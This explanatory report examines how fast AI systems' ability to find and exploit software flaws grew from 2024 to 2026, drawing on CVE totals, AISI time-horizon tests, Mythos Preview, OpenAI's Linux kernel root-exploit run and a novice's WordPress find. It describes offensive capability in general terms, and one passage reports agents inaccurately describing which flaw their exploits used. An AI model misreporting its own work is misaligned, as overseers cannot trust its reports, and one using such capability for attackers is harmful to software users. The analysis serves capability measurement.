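One campaign is weak evidence of how common such attacks are, so researchers also look at totals. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributed most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. The company also said that the share of flaws exploited by attackers was steady at about 1.4%.

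If the total number of flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays the same, attackers are exploiting twice as many flaws. At 1.4%, they would exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222.

VulnCheck's detailed figures don't confirm that this happened. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in each half-year by the number of CVEs published in the same period. This ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, so it has been steady only recently, if at all. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of CVEs grew by 45% and the number of exploited flaws by 10%, to 495. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, attackers would have had to exploit about 900 more in four and a half months. The 1.4% quoted in November may be the figure for the first half of the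 year.

Google's narrower count rose faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as summarised by Greig (2026) in *Google*, counts 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. The group attributed the increase mainly to attackers quickly turning dangerous known flaws into attacks, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. It thought attackers might find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to search for unknown flaws.

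The share of published flaws that attackers exploit helps people decide what to patch. Since attackers use only a small minority of flaws, Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends prioritising those with evidence of exploitation instead of relying on severity scores. But the share is a poor measure of danger. It falls when defenders publish thousands more flaws, even if attackers are as active as before. Each flaw also counts only once, whether attackers used it against one organisation or 10,000.

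Recent figures also look lower because evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after a flaw becomes public. The count for flaws published in 2026 will therefore keep growing. Garrity partly avoids this problem by counting only flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, nearly the same as in his comparison figures for 2024 and 2025. By that measure, the surge in published flaws had not yet caused a surge in early exploitation.

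Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. He concluded that flaws found with AI are no more likely to be exploited than others. That is reasonable for flaws that defenders find and report, but it can't be extended to flaws that attackers find with AI, because attackers don't submit them for a CVE number.

If 495 exploited flaws were 1.4% of the total, there were about 35,000 CVEs in that half-year, and the 1,061 with a recorded link to AI were only around 3% of them. Bressers may still be right that AI drives most of the growth, since many researchers don't credit the tools they use, but his statement is an informed judgement, not a count.

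### Why attackers' discoveries stay hidden

A defender who uses AI to find a flaw has good reasons to announce it, such as credit, bounties or customers. An attacker loses the advantage as soon as the maintainers learn of the flaw. An attacker's discovery normally enters the public record only if someone detects the attack, works out which flaw it used and publishes the result, and victims may prefer to say nothing.

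Even the detected cases are easy to miss. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoys, which are real but deliberately vulnerable machines. Only 12 of those flaws were on CISA's list. The first evidence for the 495 exploited flaws came from 79 sources, so anyone relying on a few of them would have missed many.

Working out whether AI was involved is even harder, because an exploit does not normally show whether a person or a model wrote it. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign because the attackers had used its service, but it can't see what people do with other companies' models. Attackers who run a downloadable model on their own computers leave no record with any AI company.

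Google says that attackers knew of the SQLite flaw CVE-2025-6965 first. It has not identified them, so nobody outside Google knows whether they used AI to find it.

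## Measurements over time: how fast the capability grew

AI systems rapidly got better at finding real software flaws between mid-2024 and late 2025. The many milestones they passed in that period are poor evidence of this growth. Tests that gave successive models the same tasks are better evidence, and results from 2026 show whether the growth continued.

### Why a list of firsts gives no rate

Each first involved a different target and amount of effort. Big Sleep searched one database program, Heelan ran a few hundred queries about one part of the Linux kernel, and the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge spent $359,000. Someone who makes ten times as many attempts with the same model will find about ten times as many flaws, at least until the easy ones run out. Most announcements give the number of flaws found but not the number of attempts.

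The date of a first success also depends on when somebody tried. Google found its SQLite flaw with a model it was already offering to the public, so another team might have managed it sooner. The ability existed by the date of the first success, but it may have appeared earlier. Failed attempts would help narrow down the date, but companies seldom publish them.

The AI Cyber Challenge's rise from 37% to 86% came from two different contests. Some other comparisons hold more constant. Heelan gave three models the same question, though it was about only one known flaw. CyberGym covers 1,507 known flaws, and the best score on it rose from 17.9% to 83.1% in ten months, though companies were also improving the software around their models.

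### The same kind of task since 2023

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023. In a typical task, the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden string. AISI rates each task's difficulty by how much experience a person would need to complete it.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. Expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years of experience, and no model completed one before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. Some of that score reflects higher spending, because Mythos Preview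 could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the budget AISI uses for long-run comparisons.

OpenAI released o3, the model that found Heelan's kernel flaw, in the same month that a model first completed an expert-level task. The milestones of 2025 came while scores were rising on AISI's tasks, which had nothing to do with SQLite, Linux or HackerOne. This is good evidence that the milestones were part of a general improvement rather than a run of lucky successes. But AISI's tasks measure only a related skill, because every task contains a weakness and the model doesn't have to search millions of lines of code for it.

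### Measuring ability in human working time

A success rate stops being useful once models solve nearly every task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, devised a measure called the time horizon, which can keep rising. It is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a given chance of success.

Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied the method to hacking. He collected 552 tasks, from completing a single command to contest puzzles that had taken a strong team 25 hours, and estimated how long an expert would need for each. He ran each model once on every task and fitted this curve to the results:

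P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here β is the task's difficulty, measured as the logarithm of the human time, θ is the model's ability, and *a* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When β equals θ, the chance of success is one half, so θ gives the 50% horizon. For an 80% chance, β must be lower than θ by 1.39/*a*. Subtracting a fixed amount from the logarithm of a time divides the time by a fixed number, so if *a* stays the same, the 80% horizon is a constant fraction of the 50% horizon, and both should double at the same rate.

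Peters found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every five months and had reached six minutes by mid-2025. He called his work a rough research note, and it has clear weaknesses. He is a software engineer, not a security specialist, and he used AI to help estimate how long most of the tasks take people. Many of the tasks were probably in the models' training data, and models searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their access. The trend is based on only seven models, none released between March 2022 and June 2024.

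AISI made its own estimates with better data. It timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, worked with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The results can be compared with AISI's later figures, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

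| Estimate | Period | Chance of success | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | from early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | from late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | from 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | from 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

The two estimates for recent years agree fairly well. With a doubling time of five months, the horizon grows about fivefold in a year, and with eight months it grows nearly threefold. The estimates for the longer period agree much less. Peters and Lyptus both measure growth from 2019, but Lyptus's doubling time is almost twice as long.

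AISI's revision from 8 months to 4.7 may also overstate the acceleration. The second estimate starts in late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared, so it leaves out the slower years. AISI had described the earlier figure of 8 months as an upper bound.

The horizons are less reliable than the rate at which they grow. For mid-2025, Peters put the 50% horizon at six minutes and AISI put it at over an hour. One likely reason is that Peters based his times partly on the fastest teams in hacking contests, who finish much sooner than an ordinary expert. If all the time estimates are too short by the same factor, the horizons will be too, but the doubling time will not change.

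Programming ability grew at a similar rate. AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The similarity suggests that hacking ability grew largely because models were getting better at long technical tasks in general.

### The forecasts of 2025 were too low

By April 2026, the capability had grown more than these trends implied. AISI estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Seven months of growth at the faster rate would have raised that to about 45 minutes. But in April, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six AISI tasks that take experts eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. Sonnet 4.5 was slightly behind the best models of its time, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

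AISI could no longer measure the best models properly. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so it could not tell where Mythos Preview would start to fail. It also restricted the models to a simple set of tools and 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the token limit, they succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI did not know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

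Models also got better at longer attacks. In 2025 AISI found that they still struggled with multi-step attacks on simulated networks. The next year it tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. These networks had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results don't resolve Heelan's doubts about automating an intrusion into a network that people are watching.

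### Mythos Preview and the size of the jump

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. One of Anthropic's own tests supports this concern. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test.

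Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 security benchmarks into a single index and drew a straight line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the line predicted. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the jump is clear but its size is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line. The index includes AISI's tests, so it is only partly independent of AISI's findings.

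Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw, and the best models had nearly maxed out every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations were publishing. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. The company AISLE reported that even small downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, but recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large program.

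Epoch AI also cited curl, where Mythos found only one minor vulnerability in May, as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos could find. But curl's maintainers announced fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities in October 2026, which weakens this argument. Unless most of those were introduced after the May scan, Mythos missed many.

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputed that Mythos broke the trend, arguing that its abilities were about what one would expect given the time that had passed and the model's larger size. In his view, the real break was that companies could again make their models bigger. This is mostly a disagreement about the cause, since either way defenders had less time to prepare than the trend had suggested.

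### 948 ways to take over a Linux machine

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI had a large group of agents running an unreleased model search the latest Linux kernel. The company's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 flaws, each with a working exploit that turns an ordinary user account into root, the account with full control of the machine. An attacker would first need some access to the machine, so these flaws are less dangerous than those that anyone on the network can exploit.

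Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, describes how agents first picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel's more than 40 million lines. Other agents went through this code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third group reproduced 1,724 of these. The agents then wrote 1,169 root exploits that worked against the standard protections, and 948 remained after OpenAI merged those that relied on the same flaw.

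Heelan's experiment 17 months earlier covered 12,000 lines of code. About one report in 50 was right, and he had no exploit. OpenAI's agents covered nearly three million lines, and 75% of their suspected flaws proved real. Heelan's model answered from text alone, while OpenAI used a system of agents with tools, so the change in model explains only part of the difference.

Heelan had not seen any new techniques in his QuickJS tests in January, but in a sample of 166 exploits, the agents used ten that were new to OpenAI's researchers and the outside experts they consulted. The agents' own reports were not always accurate. When people checked an early batch of 200 exploits, 20 had reached root through a different unknown flaw from the one the agent was supposed to use. OpenAI then added an independent check.

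The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the same figure. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws. That leaves about 630 new ones, at roughly $1,900 each. Outsiders cannot repeat the run without the model, though the kernel's maintainers can test the flaws themselves.

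The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) says OpenAI had reported 24 such exploits in June, found with an earlier model. Going from 24 to 948 in about four months would mean doubling every three to four weeks, far faster than any measured growth in ability. OpenAI had a stronger model by October, but it had also built a system for searching the kernel on a large scale.

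### Why the number of published flaws is rising

The same difficulty affects the public totals. Google's September 2026 study, as quoted by The Hacker News, counted 5,045 published flaws in January and 10,740 in August. The number Google classed as high-risk rose from 131 to 350. High-risk flaws grew faster than the total, so trivial reports alone can't explain the increase.

Google also found that flaws discovered with AI were more likely than others to allow remote code execution, Kovacs reported in a separate SecurityWeek article that month. Remote code execution lets an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine, often over a network. AI may be especially good at finding such flaws, but people also choose which software to examine, and a company with an expensive model will probably start where a flaw would do the most damage. Researchers may also be more eager to mention AI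 when the flaw is serious.

Better models are one cause of the rising totals. In AISI's long-run comparison, every model had the same token limit and similar simple tools, and the results still improved quickly. Anthropic's Firefox test supports the same conclusion, and OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities.

Better software around the models also has a measurable effect. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's instructions and tools, and its score on a set of security tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved agent needed 13% of the tokens the old one used to succeed on 25% of the tasks, which is equivalent to getting almost eight times as much computing for the same budget.

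Spending matters most when the search is large. On AISI's simulated networks, models kept making progress up to 100 million tokens, and newer models gained the most from a larger budget. Spending and ability therefore increase each other's effect, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the growth.

More people are also searching, and their work overlaps. About a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI found were already under discussion. This overlap gives a rough idea of how many flaws are left. If OpenAI's search and everyone else's had been independent, it would mean that other people had found about a third of the flaws of this kind. But everyone tends to find the easy ones first, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the true share was probably below a third.

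Part of the surge in 2026 comes from mistakes that had been in the code for years. Once people have fixed those, yearly totals may fall even if models continue to improve, though not to zero, because new code brings new flaws. A falling count would therefore be no better a measure of ability than the rising one. A fairer test would be to give each new model the same frozen copy of a program and the same budget, and count both the real flaws and the false reports.

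### How soon everyone else has it

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate that the best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well on security benchmarks as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Other evaluators got similar results for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models in most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

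By late 2026, anyone could download a model stronger than those behind the milestones of 2024 and 2025. Its developer can't monitor how people use it, ban them or withdraw the model. Price is not much of a barrier either. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

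*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, in the newsletter Risky Business, concludes that nobody can now restrict this ability to well-meaning users. That is probably true in the long run, but a half-year delay still helps if defenders use it to fix their software. The closed models' developers have an even longer lead, because the estimates compare released models and OpenAI searched Linux with a model it had not released.

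Defenders have so far been slow to use that time. Seven months after Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos, the company's dashboard showed patches for about 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers. Many of those reports were recent, but the wait for fixes was already about as long as closed models' lead over downloadable ones.

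## What ordinary chatbot use shows and misses

In the first week of August 2025, security specialists announced some of the best results so far in finding software flaws with AI. That same week, many ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, was disappointing.

### One week in August 2025

On Monday 4 August, Heather Adkins announced 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*. That Friday, DARPA announced the results of the AI Cyber Challenge. XBOW published its post about ranking first worldwide on HackerOne on 18 August, but Waisman wrote that the company had reached first place just before the Black Hat security conference, which was also in the first week of the month.

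OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that GPT-5 would give even free users the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence. Soon after its release, users posted examples of the model making simple mistakes in maths and geography, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wrote that no honest person could still believe that making models bigger would be enough to reach human-level AI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout is not going smoothly* (2025) reported that users of the betting site Polymarket overwhelmingly expected Google to have the best model by the end of the month.

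Some of the anger over GPT-5 had little to do with its ability. OpenAI had removed older models from ChatGPT, and *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes customers who missed them because they had used them as therapists and friends. People grew attached to other chatbots too. Five days before the GPT-5 release, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for a Claude model that Anthropic had shut off, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

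Many users also did not see GPT-5 at its best. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that software called a router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of both models. Altman said the router had broken for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Axios judged the fast model a much smaller advance than the reasoning model.

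Social media posts, press reports and bets do not show how many of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were disappointed. GPT-5 was the best model available on general benchmarks, ranking first of the 136 models tracked at the time in Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. But it scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, and two models that OpenAI and xAI had released in June and July scored 147. People who already used the best models therefore had little reason to notice a difference.

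### GPT-5 inside XBOW's agent

None of that week's security results came from GPT-5, so contrasting them with the model's reception proves little by itself. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025), which XBOW published on 15 August, offers a better comparison. It describes the results of putting GPT-5 into the company's agent.

OpenAI's own tests had found no progress in hacking. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored slightly below the older o3 on contest puzzles, and it solved none of the simulated-network scenarios without help. XBOW's agent had until then used a combination of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. With GPT-5 in their place, its results improved sharply:

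| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Flaws found by the other set-up that this one also found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median number of steps to a working exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives in tests for reading private files | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also repeated a short run against live HackerOne targets. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many in the same time.

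De Moor and Ziegler could not fully explain the improvement with GPT-5, but they had seen how earlier reasoning models failed. An agent using DeepSeek's R1 model once reasoned for many minutes before sending any request to the website it was testing. It concluded without checking that a flaw existed and wrote an elaborate attack in which every address was wrong. Finding a flaw takes a lot of exploring, and GPT-5 explored better. It wrote long, correct sequences of terminal commands that gathered information and then acted on the result. Someone who asks a chatbot a geography question doesn't see that skill.

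XBOW sells this agent, so it had a reason to publicise the result. It ran GPT-5 at the high reasoning setting, according to a note on its chart reported by Kellogg (2025), so some of the improvement may come from more computing per answer. The human tester strayvoltage tried the model and reached the opposite conclusion in the blog post *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025*. He or she thought many claims about AI testers were inflated.

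Both accounts could be right if XBOW's tools and repeated runs explain the difference. OpenAI had already written in its system card that its test results were probably lower bounds and that better supporting software could raise them substantially.

### Which models the milestones used

Several of the milestones relied on models that anyone could use. Google found the first SQLite flaw with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Heelan queried o3 through OpenAI's ordinary paid service. Before GPT-5, XBOW's best combination was Claude Sonnet 4 with Gemini 2.5. In the AI Cyber Challenge, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for their models, and the second-place team avoided the most expensive ones.

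Most chatbot users had access to a capable model, although free users might rarely have reached the strongest version. In 2026, AI companies kept some of their best models from the public, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 came close to the restricted Mythos Preview within a month.

### Why chatbot users did not notice

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to find a software flaw. To repeat Heelan's smaller test, a user would have had to paste in 3,300 lines of kernel code and ask about one class of memory error. Most everyday requests are much easier, and once a model handles a request well, a better model can't improve the answer much. Axios pointed out that even GPT-5's main strength, programming, was unlikely to produce examples that spread on social media the way AI images had.

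A user who did ask would normally have asked once, whereas Heelan asked 100 times. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the seven systems sent 1.9 million queries to language models, at an average cost of about four cents each, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A person typing one question a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 11 years to send that many. The systems also varied their approach. Fuzzing Brain, for example, had 23 strategies, each written as its own Python script.

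These systems also gave their models far more tools and information than a chatbot user would. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models in five of the seven systems could use a debugger and see which parts of the program an input had reached. Theori's system also estimated the model's confidence from its word probabilities, which a chat window does not show. When an input was ready, the system ran the program on it to see whether it crashed.

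In an ordinary chat, the user sees the model's claim that a flaw is real but no test of that claim. Tools that test the model's answers were public. Trail of Bits offered its competition system, Buttercup, as a free download that same week, but few people who use a chatbot to draft emails would have had a reason to install it.

Without such a check, the user has to recognise a correct answer. Heelan could pick out o3's report of the new kernel flaw from about 50 others because he knew the code well. In NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*, XBOW's Dolan-Gavitt says very few people have the expertise to find new flaws and build exploits for them. Some people without that expertise asked chatbots to find flaws and sent the invented ones they got to curl's maintainers.

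The successes were also hard for the public to examine. Google and DARPA withheld details of the real flaws so that attackers could not use them before a fix existed. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* reported that Google's announcement of the 20 flaws left out even the CVE numbers.

Even the limited information Google publishes early has drawn criticism. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked that early publication put pressure on companies to fix flaws quickly. But he worried that naming a product without saying how severe the flaw was could cause needless panic, and noted that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

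Secrecy about software flaws makes AI systems' mistakes easier for the public to see than their discoveries. A user can post a screenshot of a chatbot's geography mistake within seconds, and anyone can see that it is wrong. The details of a real flaw found by an AI system may not appear until months later, and few people can judge them.

Chatbots also refuse some requests that sound like hacking, so even a user who asked might have seen less than the model could do.

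### A reporter with no coding experience

In late 2026, a reporter with no coding experience used two free, ordinary AI models to find, test and report a software flaw in six hours. Otto, who works at the security news site CyberScoop, describes the process in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026). He got the idea from a talk by Michael Aiello of OpenAI about the flood of poor AI bug reports. The flood had led some maintainers to stop accepting reports altogether, Otto wrote in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (2026).

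Otto first asked Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 what kind of software to examine. He wanted to avoid both abandoned programs and ones that thousands of experts had already studied, such as Linux. The model recommended actively maintained software that was complex enough to hide a mistake. The search narrowed to WordPress plugins, which add features to websites, and Gemini suggested the kind that manage files. He chose WPIDE, which lets a site's administrator edit files and run code. More than 40,000 sites use it. He then followed the AI's instructions for searching the code, treating terms he didn't understand "like directions on a map".

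The flaw he found allows cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in. WordPress plugins can guard against this by requiring a token that helps show the request came from the site's own pages. WPIDE checked for the token on only one of its eight administration pages. If a logged-in administrator opened the attacker's page, the attacker could run code on the website's server.

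Otto's technical report, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (2026), describes the tests that confirmed this. Harmless test code created a file on the server, and a second forged request 21 minutes later ran the code again. Even a person who can't read code can see whether a file has appeared, so the tests gave him the check that an ordinary chat lacks. Patchstack, which handles reports about WordPress plugins, confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and the developers fixed it nine days after it was reported.

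He still needed more than a single question. The AI helped him choose a target and gave him step-by-step instructions, and Patchstack's staff checked the result. He also knew roughly how the industry works from his job. He did not need a third model or any special access.

The flaw was probably easier to find than most because it was a variant of a known one. A similar flaw in WPIDE had become public in July 2026, and the developers had only partly fixed it. Google had first set Big Sleep to look for variants of this kind. Otto's account also describes a single success, and people who spend six hours finding nothing seldom write about it. His models were more than a year newer than those of August 2025, so his success does not show that a novice could have done the same then.

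An expert could get much further with a model available on ordinary paid plans. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* describes how Adam Kues, of the security company Searchlight Cyber, found a way to take over a standard WordPress site that had no plugins, without logging in. He removed the code's change history so that the model could not take answers from it, then told the model to run up to four agents for at least six hours. Unlike Otto, who let the model guide him, Kues knew which result would matter and how its output might mislead him.

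By November 2026, a patient user could see AI systems' ability to find real software flaws by asking for the right task and testing the answer. Otto suspected that thousands of people were making the same discovery, including some who "mean harm". In August 2025 the ability took more skill to see, but most users missed it because they had no reason to look, not because anyone had hidden it.

### Whether AI progress had stalled

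AI systems kept getting better at finding software flaws in 2025, even though chatbots felt much the same as before and the disappointment with GPT-5 seemed to suggest that AI had stopped improving. On XBOW's internal benchmark, the success rate rose from around 25% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 to 79% with GPT-5 in August. XBOW chose that benchmark itself, but the British government's tests also showed hacking ability growing quickly over the same period.

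Ordinary chatbot use doesn't show how well a model works with tools over many attempts, because a user's impression depends on the tasks they try, the first answer they get and its tone. Careful testing can miss this ability too. OpenAI's specialists had tested GPT-5 on hacking tasks and found it no better than o3, but XBOW got far better results from GPT-5 a week after its release.

The complaints were still good evidence about ChatGPT as a product. A wrong first answer matters to someone who asks once and acts on it, and the broken router was a real fault. Marcus also claimed, more broadly, that making models bigger would not lead to human-level AI. Progress at finding software flaws does not refute that, since a system can improve enormously at one kind of task and remain poor at others.

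### Whether other work hides similar gains

Finding software flaws benefits more than most work does from repeated attempts, because an automatic check can pick out the correct one. AI's gains in finding flaws therefore don't show that it made equally large, unnoticed gains in every other kind of work.

Most work can't be checked this way. No program can test within seconds whether a business plan or a piece of medical advice works. A person would have to read every version and might not recognise the best one, so repeated attempts lose most of their benefit.

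Experts rejected many AI-written patches for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws even though the patches had passed every automatic test, and XBOW's validators worked less well on flaws that depended on a company's own rules. Progress in finding crashes is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can judge what a program is supposed to do.

Similar gains are more likely in other work where software can test the answer, such as programming and parts of mathematics. Kues adapted his instructions from a prompt that OpenAI had used to solve a mathematical conjecture, so at least one method carried over from mathematics to hacking. Some of the skills used in hacking, such as GPT-5's ability to write long terminal commands, are also useful outside security. There may also be hidden gains in work without automatic checks, but experts would have to grade the results by hand to find them.
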